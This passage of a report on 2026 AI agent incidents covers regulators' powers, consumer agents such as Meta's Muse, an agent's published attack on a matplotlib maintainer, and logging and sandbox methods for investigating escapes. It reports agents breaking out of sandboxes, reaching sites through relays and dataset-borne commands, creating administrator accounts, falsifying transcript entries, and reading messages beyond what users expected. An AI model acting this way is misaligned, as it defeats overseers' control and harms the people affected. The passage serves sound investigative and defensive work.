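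The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can subpoena documents and testimony from companies without having to show that an event fits a definition of an AI incident. Its power rests on the law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which does not exclude training or testing. If a company told customers that it kept its agents under control, records of a training run could help show whether that was true.

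The FTC, however, is concerned with how the companies treat consumers, and the owner of a hacked website may not be one. It also normally keeps subpoenaed material confidential, so it could obtain the transcript of the Medicare visit and reach a firm conclusion about what happened without Australians seeing the evidence.

Legislatures can publish more of what they learn, but they do not always ask for technical records. In the US, Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by 1 October about the Hugging Face attack. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before an Australian parliamentary committee and described new safeguards. The correspondence tabled in November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman is the best public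 record of who knew what in Canberra. A similar request for the site's logs and settings, with sensitive details removed now that staff know about the vulnerability, could answer several of the questions about the agent.

Police can seize records only if they suspect a crime. The main US law against hacking requires intentional access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta argue that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare case. Australia's review suggests considering a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. A court applying such a law would need to know how the company had limited and monitored the agent, so sandbox settings and alert logs would become central evidence.

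Services Australia had no obvious quick way to compel a company in California to hand over a transcript, and relied on OpenAI's offer to provide evidence. Smaller organisations could seek the records through the courts, but this takes time and money, and many would not bother without proof of serious damage.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Australian government intends to change this by creating an AI safety regulator that can enforce significant penalties, and by introducing legislation in 2027. The obligations under consideration include rapid notice of incidents, independent evaluation of models and security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", which would include training and testing. For now, the review recommends only that officials consider mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the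 review creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

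## What is known about agents in everyday use

The incidents that prompted these inquiries mostly happened while companies were training or testing models. Since September, millions of people have started giving agents personal errands and access to their email, phones and payment cards. There is much less evidence about these agents, and most of it comes from the companies that sell them.

### What Muse and Dots can do without asking

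Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Paul (2026) reports for Reuters, in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, that about a quarter of account holders return each day, which would be at least 2.5 million people. OpenAI released its rival agents, called Dots, in September too, at first only on the more expensive plans. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. Dots can proactively browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects.

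Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, runs on a separate virtual machine for each user in Meta's cloud. The machine has a browser and a command line, and Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. In its launch announcement, quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Meta says Muse can fill out forms and negotiate on a user's behalf. TWiT.tv's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026) summarises the limits that Meta describes. The user has to approve every purchase, and by default Muse also asks before important actions such as sending email. A separate program checks what Muse sends to the internet, and Muse cannot switch it off. Users can also make Muse ask before it visits any website, and an activity log shows them what it did.

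The purchase rule is strong. It applies even when the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). It would have stopped the tour company's agent from buying a ferry ticket when the company had asked only for the price. But the rule doesn't cover the many things an agent does for its user that aren't purchases.

### Permissions that cover more than the user expects

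A few days after the launch, a Muse user named Matt Robb posted screenshots about an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse had negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, given out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. Muse's settings and activity log from that day should show which. Either way, Robb learned of the arrangement too late to decide whether he wanted a stranger at his door.

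Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described Muse doing things they did not want. One employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she had not connected Muse to Signal. A colleague found that, on Android phones, Muse had permission by default to read notifications, which can include the text of messages.

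Reuters then tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it read them through notifications on an Android phone, and through screenshots and accessibility tools on an Apple laptop. In both cases it bypassed the feature meant for connecting other apps. The test shows that Muse could read the messages when asked, but the evidence that it does so unprompted is still the employees' own reports.

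Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse can use other apps only with permissions that people explicitly grant. That defence is weaker if the user granted the permission during setup without understanding how Muse might use it. A person who lets an agent see notifications so that it can mention a delayed parcel has not clearly agreed to let it read a sister's messages, but nobody had written that limit down, as with the Philadelphia murder tip.

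Other employees received bank balances that were not theirs. One had used Muse mainly to check fishing weather and tides when it sent him the balances of two accounts he had never discussed with it. He feared they belonged to somebody else. Meta said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and Reuters could not establish which explanation was right. If the balances were real, Muse leaked someone's financial data, which is much more serious than inventing a figure. Meta could probably find out by checking whether any other user's Muse had handled those exact figures.

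We can't tell from these reports how often agents do something unwanted, because many came from a group set up for reporting problems, and an employee who saw nothing odd had no reason to post. Even a very low rate would produce a steady supply of reports. If Muse did something unwanted for one in every 100,000 of its daily users, that would be about 25 cases a day.

### A million tool calls

Estimating a rate requires a sample that does not depend on complaints. The largest published one, in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses data from late 2025 and early 2026, before both Muse and Dots. Part of it is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. The rest comes from Claude Code, the company's own programming agent, whose sessions the researchers could follow from start to finish. Privacy constraints kept the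 researchers from reading the underlying data, so they used Claude to classify it.

About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. In 73%, a person appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample this size.

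The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when there was none, but its "no involvement" labels were nearly always correct. Involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, so people supervise agents least closely on the tasks where a mistake may be hardest to spot.

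The study did not measure how often agents did something their users had not allowed, so the 73% is not a measure of the share of actions that stayed in scope. An agent can send a welcome reminder with nobody watching, and a tired person can approve a harmful command without reading it.

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns approvals off. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that, as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

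That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption shows only that someone was watching that turn. In the other 91% of turns, the user may have been following closely or not watching at all. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those cases could have involved overstepping, but the categories are too broad to tell.

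Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This seems quite unlike the agents in the 2026 incidents, which worked around every obstacle, but the situations were different. A Claude Code user is usually there to answer, whereas the agents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had nobody to ask. The median Claude Code turn lasted 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile, which nearly doubled in three months, was a little over 45 minutes. The study therefore includes very little of the long, unattended work in which the worst known behaviour occurred.

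The sample also contains little of the shopping and form-filling that Muse and Dots do. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field Anthropic names accounted for more than a few per cent. Sampling by tool call adds to this imbalance, because a programming agent that edits files 1,000 times is 200 times as likely to appear as an agent that books a ferry in five steps. Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably security tests, which the researchers could not separate from real use.

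In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, up to April 2026. By then users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Anthropic was studying how well people without programming experience can direct an agent, a separate question from whether the agent keeps to its limits.

### What developers disclose

No other developer has to publish such measurements, and few seem to publish much about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It covers 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 products for businesses.

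For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found none from outside testers. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself rather than its underlying language model. Testing the language model alone would not have found the Signal problem on Android phones, for example, because a default setting caused it. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls disclosure "dangerously lagging".

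The findings on oversight are just as sparse. Twelve of the products either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. Several of the business products had no documented way to stop an agent that was running autonomously. Such a control may exist without being documented, and a developer may run careful tests without publishing them. But customers choosing between agents can't tell which developers are careful.

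Website owners are in a worse position than customers. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing to other people or sites that the visitor was an AI. Tom Loosemore, who built a site for looking up British bin collection dates, tested this on Muse by having a friend in the US ask it for a date. Muse could have used either of two services meant for software, but it used the ordinary website as a person would and did not declare itself (Loosemore 2026, *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*). This was one informal test, but Loosemore adds that Amazon publicly gave the same lack of transparency as its reason for blocking Muse. An agent that looks like a person in the server log is hard to trace even when it has done nothing wrong, and signed agent identities are meant to solve this problem.

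### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

People with questions about Muse can at least ask a known company, but in February 2026 an agent did harm in public while nobody knew who was running it. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project requires a human to take part in contributions. The agent then researched Shambaugh's background and past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping and speculated about his motives. It later posted an apology.

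Shambaugh investigated the case himself and wrote about it on his blog. The account was publicly active day and night for about 59 hours, and the post attacking him appeared roughly eight hours in. This is good evidence that software produced most of the activity, because no one types at regular intervals for two and a half days. It is much weaker evidence that the agent attacked Shambaugh without being told to, since a person could have let it run by itself for 58 hours and still taken a minute to give that instruction.

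About a week after the attack, someone claiming to be the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people can install on their own machines, and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They said they had given it little day-to-day guidance, had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it went up. They also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down.

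Shambaugh thinks the agent most likely wrote the attack without being told to. The personality file supports this view, since an agent with those instructions might well treat a rejection as a fight to win. But the claim that nobody ordered the attack comes from the agent's anonymous operator, who has the most reason to make it. A complete, unedited transcript of the agent's activity could confirm the claim. The model companies would also have received the messages leading up to the post, and their copies would be harder for the operator to change.

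It is well established that the agent published the post and that its operator left it running for days afterwards. The operator could have ended the run at any time, whether or not they ordered the attack. Shambaugh could close the agent's requests on his own project and complain to the companies hosting its accounts, but he could not end the run, reach the machine or even find out whose it was.

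### Hosted agents and agents at home

Muse and MJ Rathbun are examples of two ways to run an agent. A third way is to run the model itself on the user's machine, using weights that anyone can download. These differences affect who could investigate or stop an incident.

| Arrangement | Who holds the transcript | Who can end the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted product, such as Muse | The provider; the user sees an activity log | The user or the provider |
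| Agent program on the user's machine, with a model reached over the internet | The user; each model company sees the requests sent to it | The user; a model company can cut off its own model |
| Agent program and downloaded model, both on the user's machine | The user, if anyone | The user |

A hosted agent is the easiest kind to oversee because the provider can search its records, end a run and change the rules for every user at once. Meta could deal with a faulty default on millions of phones this way, but the same central control lets one bad default reach all of those phones. Searching the records also intrudes on privacy, because a personal agent's transcripts are full of its user's email, health and money. Anthropic's researchers accepted a less accurate study to avoid reading their customers' data. A provider looking for misconduct would face the same choice between accuracy and privacy,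 with much more intimate material.

In the middle arrangement, a company still runs the model but sees far less of what the agent does. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. It might receive a request to summarise a programmer's career and, an hour later, one to make an angry draft more forceful, without being able to connect them. Linking requests is even harder if the operator switches companies halfway through. Cutting the agent off may also achieve little if its operator can sign up with another provider the same day.

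When someone runs a downloaded model, no AI company receives any data from its use. The operator can remove the model's safeguards, keep no transcript and delete whatever the program saves by default. A website can still block the agent, a cloud company can shut down a rented machine, and police can seize a computer once they know where it is. But in each case somebody must first notice the harm and then trace it using only the affected site's records.

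Agents that people run at home do not necessarily misbehave more often than commercial ones. Many of their users are enthusiasts who watch them closely, and keeping personal data off a company's servers is a good reason to run one. But no one can count these agents or their actions. Studies of deployed agents cover almost only commercial products, so there is little data on home agents, which are the hardest to oversee.

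### Which kinds of escape have reached everyday use

The best-supported claim is that agents sometimes act without anyone watching. Robb did not know about his visitor, Meta's employees did not find out what Muse could read until it sent them odd messages, and the operator says nobody read the attack on Shambaugh before it appeared. At least a quarter of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample showed no sign of human involvement, though most of those were presumably harmless.

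The evidence that agents act out of scope is good but less clear-cut, because ordinary users seldom say exactly what they allow. Reading a private message that the user never meant to share is a fairly clear example. The matplotlib post is harder to classify. It was a personal attack on a volunteer, but the agent's operator had ruled out so little that it may have been within scope.

None of these cases involved a boundary breach of the kind seen at Hugging Face. Muse used permissions it already had on the phone and laptop, and MJ Rathbun used accounts set up for it. OpenAI's comparison of its research and product setups is consistent with these cases, though it did not sample real customers. An agent could easily take an unrecoverable action when a home user keeps no transcript, but there is no confirmed example.

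Nothing in this evidence suggests that anyone lost the ability to stop an agent. Meta could have ended any Muse run, and MJ Rathbun stayed online because its operator chose to leave it on. But Shambaugh did not know who the operator was, and for several days was in much the same position as if nobody could stop the agent.

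## The records that would establish how far an agent reached

Scott Shambaugh could read all of the attack an AI agent wrote about him, but he could not tell which model had written it or whose machine the agent ran on, because other people held the records he needed. To settle a case like this, an investigator has to establish the agent's reach, meaning every system it read from, wrote to or ran code on, directly or through another service.

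No single record shows how far an agent reached. Suppose a hotel accuses a tour company's AI agent of copying its guest list at 14:02 on 3 May. The tour company's logs cover the agent's request only until it leaves the company's network, and the hotel's logs begin when a request arrives, so the case depends on whether anyone can match the request in one set of logs to the request in the other.

### Network logs and separate credentials

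The tour company should keep its network log on the gateway, not on the machine where the agent runs, because an agent that takes control of a machine can edit any log stored there. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and another did the same that night. When the second agent tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went out through the package service instead. A log inside that virtual machine could no longer be trusted, but a separate log at the network boundary could still record the blocked attempt.

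A gateway log records where a machine connected, when, and how much data moved. If the hotel's guest list is 300 megabytes and the agent's machine received only 40 kilobytes from the hotel all day, the agent did not copy the whole list over that connection. But the log does not cover traffic that took another route.

A record also may not show which agent was responsible if several use the same connection. Giving each agent its own login or key is supposed to solve this. But OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the package service, so an entry under that login could have come from any of them. The company had designed its network controls partly to prevent "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions", and the shared login worked against that aim.

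Replacing a shared login is only a start. After OpenAI withdrew its shared login in July, agents built their next message board with requests that needed no login. Agents also created their own accounts, including 22 administrator accounts that responders removed on 20 July. A credential is good evidence of identity only if the service refuses anonymous requests and the agent can't create accounts or share its key. The tour company can prevent sharing by keeping each key on the gateway, which adds it to outgoing requests so that the agent never sees it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to take a similar precaution by keeping the access keys for its models outside the test environment.

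### Why a relayed request looks like a visit to the relay

Many ordinary websites will open a page on a visitor's behalf. If the tour company's agent asks a public translation site to translate the hotel's guest page, the agent connects to the translation site, which makes its own connection to the hotel, fetches the page and sends back the text.

The tour company's gateway handles only the first connection, so it logs a visit to a translation site at 14:02, and the hotel logs a visit from that site at the same time. Neither log has to identify the company at the other end. Only the translation site's own log could link the two visits, and that site may serve thousands of people a minute and keep its records for a week. Matching the times and sizes of the visits would suggest a connection but not prove one.

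Agents have repeatedly used relays to reach other sites. On 26 May, a relay program that agents had placed on Hugging Face first responded successfully at 20:53 UTC. A minute later, agents used it to run a Google search, and 14 minutes after that they used it to install a second relay. A log of direct connections would have shown only visits to Hugging Face. OpenAI still reconstructed the steps, apparently because the requests passed through a web cache that recorded them in more detail.

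In July, agents had a public screenshot service open pages and return them as images, which a filter that looks for text would miss. They also controlled some of Hugging Face's servers without connecting to them, by leaving commands in a public dataset. A program on the servers checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds and posted the results. An investigator who searched OpenAI's network logs for those servers' addresses would have found no record of this activity.

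Claude's use of link shorteners to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool is a milder case. A shortener normally redirects the browser to the final page instead of fetching it, so a gateway should record both visits, even though the tool call contains only the short link.

An operator can reduce the problem by decrypting its agents' traffic at the gateway and logging the full address of each request. That address often includes the page the relay will open, but an agent can disguise that part. A safer method is to allow connections only to a short list of sites that do not fetch pages for others, though this makes a web agent much less useful. Without such a list, a gateway log can rule out a direct connection to a site but not a visit through a relay.

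### Transcripts and clocks

The transcript can fill this gap, because the agent had to write the hotel's address in its request to the translation site. But the transcript can miss what a script does if the script prints nothing, and agents can falsify entries, as some did in July.

Both weaknesses matter less if someone can compare the transcript with the gateway log line by line. To allow this, the harness should number each run, attach that number to both records, and note when it sends each tool call and when each result comes back. If the gateway log shows a visit with no matching tool call, a script may have made the visit, or someone may have changed the transcript. The request may have taken another route if a tool call has no matching visit.

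The times should come from the harness's clock, since an agent may be able to change the clock in its sandbox. Estimated times like those Wijk and colleagues had to use would not be accurate enough for the hotel's case if three agents had used the translation site within the same ten seconds.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Comparing records works only if nobody has altered them. A tamper-evident log lets people detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them. It usually relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short value called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same hash.

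In a hash chain, the program that keeps the log computes a value for each new entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

H(i) = hash(H(i−1), entry i)

H(0) is an agreed starting value. H(1), the value for the first entry, depends on H(0) and entry 1. H(2) depends on H(1) and entry 2, and H(3) depends on H(2) and entry 3, so H(3) depends on all three entries.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the effect. It starts at 0, and for each new entry it multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the price, and keeps the last two digits. The tour company's agent logs three purchases, for €12, €40 and €5, and somebody later changes the second to €10.

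| Entry | Original price | Original value | Altered price | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €12 | 12 | €12 | 12 |
| 2 | €40 | 24 | €10 | 94 |
| 3 | €5 | 73 | €5 | 63 |

The third purchase is the same in both versions, but its value has changed from 73 to 63 because it now builds on 94 instead of 24. Every later value would change as well, however long the log. Someone could easily cheat the toy function by changing the third price to €15, which would bring the last value back to 73. A real hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, makes this infeasible.

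If the tour company keeps the only copy of the chain, whoever changes the second entry can also recalculate the values after it. The log will then be consistent and end in 63, so only someone who knows it used to end in 73 can detect the change. The company should therefore regularly send the latest value to someone who cannot change the log, such as an auditor, who doesn't need to see the purchases. Deleting the last entry also leaves a consistent log, ending in 24, and the auditor's value would reveal that too.

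If the company sends the value only once an hour, an agent that gains control of the log can rewrite up to an hour of entries without contradicting the auditor's copy. OpenAI's agents moved fast enough in July to make this a real concern.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent bought a fourth ticket through a route the logging program did not cover, the log would have no entry for it, and the three recorded purchases would still give 73. If the program writes an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, the company can tell from missing entries that the program has stopped. Those entries would not show that a working program was monitoring the wrong connection.

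The hash chain also cannot show whether an entry is true. The false results in OpenAI's transcripts were already false when the harness recorded them, so a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged.

### Proving that a sandbox was sealed

If the tour company could prove that its agent had no outside connection on 3 May, it would not need to examine every line of its logs. Telling the model that it is offline does not prove this. The firm Irregular ran tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI says its models, too, were told they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had put them online.

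Reading the configuration is better, though a person can misread it or overlook a setting elsewhere that overrides it. Before the run, the most direct check is to have a test program inside the sandbox try to contact an outside server that the testers control. The program should try every kind of connection that the sandbox might allow, including requests through shared services such as a package store. Its record should show that each attempt failed, and the server's log should show that nothing arrived.

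This test needs a control. If the outside server were off, every attempt would fail and even an open sandbox would look sealed. Testers should first confirm that a machine with normal internet access can reach the server.

Anthropic's rules for outside testers now require them to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Testers should also ask the model to try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox, because the attempt may reveal a hole that a fixed list of checks would miss.

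A check before the run cannot show that the sandbox stayed sealed, because agents can change their surroundings. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to create new public entry points in the company's cloud, which may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. Operators need to repeat the test throughout the run, from a system the agent doesn't control, and log every change to the network settings. For example, tests at 10:00 and 11:00 would miss a route that opened at 10:20 and closed at 10:40, but the log would show it.

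Even a good record of such tests proves only that the routes people tried were closed. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July runs, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Physically separating the machines from the internet gives much stronger proof, because an agent would then need more than a software flaw to get out. But the separation has to include every shared service, since a package store that is online can undo it.

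### Server logs and signed requests

The hotel's server log can show what arrived and what changed there, which the tour company's records cannot. Its main weakness is usually that it gives a network address but no name. Logs also get deleted. Keeping them for 90 days would have covered the Medicare visit and the false murder tip, but not the January intrusion that Anthropic found in August.

Signed requests could supply the missing name. HTTP Message Signatures is an internet standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024, and Web Bot Auth applies it to bots and agents. The tour company would create two linked keys, keep one secret and publish the other at a standard address on its website. Its gateway would use the secret key to sign details of each request, such as the hotel's web address and the time. The request would also state where to find the published key. The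 hotel's server would fetch that key and check the signature, and the check would fail if anyone had changed the signed details or used a different key to sign them.

A valid signature identifies the operator even when the request comes from a cloud address that thousands of customers share. Researchers needed four kinds of circumstantial evidence to link the agents on the German wiki to OpenAI, and then had to wait for the company to confirm the link. With a signature from one of OpenAI's keys, they could have made the link within seconds. OpenAI began signing requests this way in 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web for its users.

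But signatures identify only the agents whose requests pass through the signing program. Agents that got out by another route matter most to an investigator, and their requests would arrive unsigned, like those of a person with a browser. Signatures also can't identify an agent that uses a relay, because the translation site sends its own request instead of the agent's. An unsigned request is therefore no evidence that the visitor was human or somebody else's agent.

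A signature that names only the tour company does not identify the run. The gateway can include a random reference number that the company can look up in its records but that means nothing to the hotel. If the hotel wants to prove later what an agent wrote in a form, the signature also has to cover the form's contents, and the hotel has to keep both the signature and the contents.

Operators have a reason not to sign, since a website can use the signature to block their agents. Amazon blocked Muse for not declaring itself, but other sites might block agents that identify themselves. Signing will probably spread only if sites give signed agents something in return, such as faster access or fewer CAPTCHAs.

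### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies have tightened isolation most for their riskiest work. OpenAI now runs untrusted code from its models in separate virtual machines. It limits network access at the sandbox and sets independent limits around the whole group of machines. High-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through another service, and the company has removed the package service from its research sandboxes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI has trained its leading models on a stored copy of the web since October.

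OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new defences. According to OpenAI's account of its training environment, the models found ways out of the hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. This account is more convincing than a report that the models found nothing, because a company has little reason to invent holes in its own defences. The findings also mean that the new sandboxes can't be assumed to be sealed just because they are new.

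Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless staff allow it. It also retired shared internal services, the kind of system OpenAI's agents exploited, and required the remaining ones to verify each other's identity. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations in October.

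Before July, OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, and whenever a model in its newer Astra class uses tools for any purpose. The company is also adding sensors on the machines and decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. Decoys don't depend on the agent's reasoning, which might be misleading.

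Anthropic's real-time monitor, which blocks suspicious tool calls, now covers the company's internal hacking evaluations. A modified version runs in higher-risk training. The modification matters because a monitor that interrupts training can accidentally reward the model for avoiding it. In late August, some high-risk training tasks did not yet have a newer version of the monitor.

Alerts have to lead to a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI automatically stops training work if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 19 July, hours passed before responders began to stop the runs. An automatic stop might have helped, but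 carrying out a stop order faster would have made little difference.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Wijk and colleagues' inquiry did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes or the accuracy of the claims in the company's own report. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike validated its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI. Anthropic's new rules for testers are public, but readers can't tell whether testers follow them.

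METR has asked for much more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such access would help explain why agents misbehave but would not show whether a sandbox is sealed today.

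Some checks would require much less access. A developer could let an outside group run the server that its sandboxes try to contact, so the group would see any connection when the developer does. It could deposit the latest values of its hash chains with that group every few minutes. It could also agree to unannounced drills, in which an approved tester stages a harmless breach and times the response. A drill would test whether somebody acts on an alert, which OpenAI failed to do in June.

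In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it is still working towards a full safety case, which is a complete argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. If such documents included the results of sandbox tests and drills, outsiders could at least check whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

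### Cost and privacy

OpenAI reported significant costs and research delays from tighter security, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in April, before its incidents came to light. SiliconANGLE suggested in August that OpenAI might have to raise prices in the long term.

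These costs come mostly from rebuilding systems and running monitors, and partly from keeping logs. Gateway logs are cheap to store. If each entry takes up 200 bytes and a company's agents make a million requests a day, a year of entries takes up 73 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Transcripts and copies of web pages are far larger, and searching them costs even more than storing them. An operator that can't afford to keep everything could keep gateway logs and hash values for years, full transcripts for several months, and the transcripts of any run that raised an alert until someone has investigated the alert.

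The privacy objection is harder to answer. A complete record of a personal agent's work contains its user's private affairs, details about people who never agreed to use the agent, and possibly passwords. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of this, and events in July showed that the intruder could be another agent.

The privacy objection is fairly weak for training and testing, because most of the tasks are artificial and the transcripts usually don't describe a real customer's life. Nearly all the serious incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing, so developers could keep full records where the known danger is greatest without recording anyone's private affairs.

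For agents like Muse, an operator can remove passwords before storing a transcript and encrypt the rest so that opening it takes two keys, one held by an outside auditor or the user. The operator should also log each time someone opens a transcript. Alternatively, a monitor can read an agent's actions as they happen and save only its alerts, but then nobody can search later for a kind of misconduct the monitor didn't recognise. Anthropic found its incidents through that kind of later search.

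An operator can delete private material from a hash-chained log without breaking the chain. The tour company can build the chain from hashes of encrypted entries, then delete an entry and keep its hash. The log will still show that there was an entry for 14:02 and that nobody has altered the ones around it. If that entry was the only record of what the agent asked the translation site to do, deleting it protects the customer's privacy but makes the request unrecoverable. No log design avoids this trade-off, so an operator can only decide in advance how long to keep the evidence, and tell the people affected.

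Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which was OpenAI's reason for limiting quotations from its agents' reasoning. Secrecy is a reason to restrict who can read the records, but not a good reason to delete them.

### The evidence for each claim

The table applies to one identified agent over a stated period. Evidence that refutes a claim about that agent would not refute the same claim about the company's other agents.

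| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope action | The agent's instructions, plus a transcript or website record that links a forbidden act to its run | A dated permission that covers the act, or complete transcripts and network logs in which every act was within the instructions |
| Boundary breach | Settings that show a working barrier, plus a network or server record of the agent getting past it | Settings that show the route was open all along, or intact logs of every route with no crossing |
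| Unobserved action | A record of the act, plus alert logs and staff messages which show that nobody responsible noticed at the time | An alert that somebody read, or a message from that time in which a responsible person describes the act |
| Unrecoverable action | No direct proof is possible; deletion records can show only that any evidence of such an act would be gone | For a suspected act, one surviving record that reveals it; for a whole period, complete and unaltered records of everything the agent could do |
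| Loss of the power to stop | New decisions by the same agent after its operator has ended the run and cut off its access, with evidence that the operator cannot shut down the model now in use | A shutdown after which the agent makes no new decisions anywhere, plus records that account for every copy of the model and every outside account it could use |

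## What a search that finds nothing can prove

Few operators have records complete enough to refute a claim of escape outright. More often, an operator searches the records it has and finds nothing. How much that proves depends mainly on how many runs it searched and what share of real cases the search would have caught. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives them much the same questions to ask about how thorough the detection was and how many patients were studied for how long.

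### From no findings to a limit

Suppose the tour company searches 1,000 of its agent's transcripts for unauthorised purchases and finds none. It believes the search would detect half of any such purchases. If the agent made one in 1% of runs, the search would have a 0.5% chance of finding one in each transcript. The chance of finding none in all 1,000 would be 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%, so a rate of 1% is very hard to reconcile with the result. If the agent made one in only 0.1% of runs, the chance of finding none would be 61%, so the result would be unsurprising.

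Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would leave a 5% chance of finding nothing. If the search covers N runs, the true rate is p and the search detects a share s of true cases, that chance is (1 − p × s)^N. It falls to 5% when N × p × s is about 3, so after a clean search, with 95% confidence:

p < 3 / (N × s)

For the tour company, the limit is 3 / (1,000 × 0.5), or 0.6% of runs.

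The table applies the formula to a hypothetical search that finds no affected runs among 141,006. Anthropic examined that many runs in the July review and found six that were affected.

| Share of true cases detected | Limit on the true rate | Cases at that rate in 141,006 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 47,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 in 4,700 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 470 | 300 |

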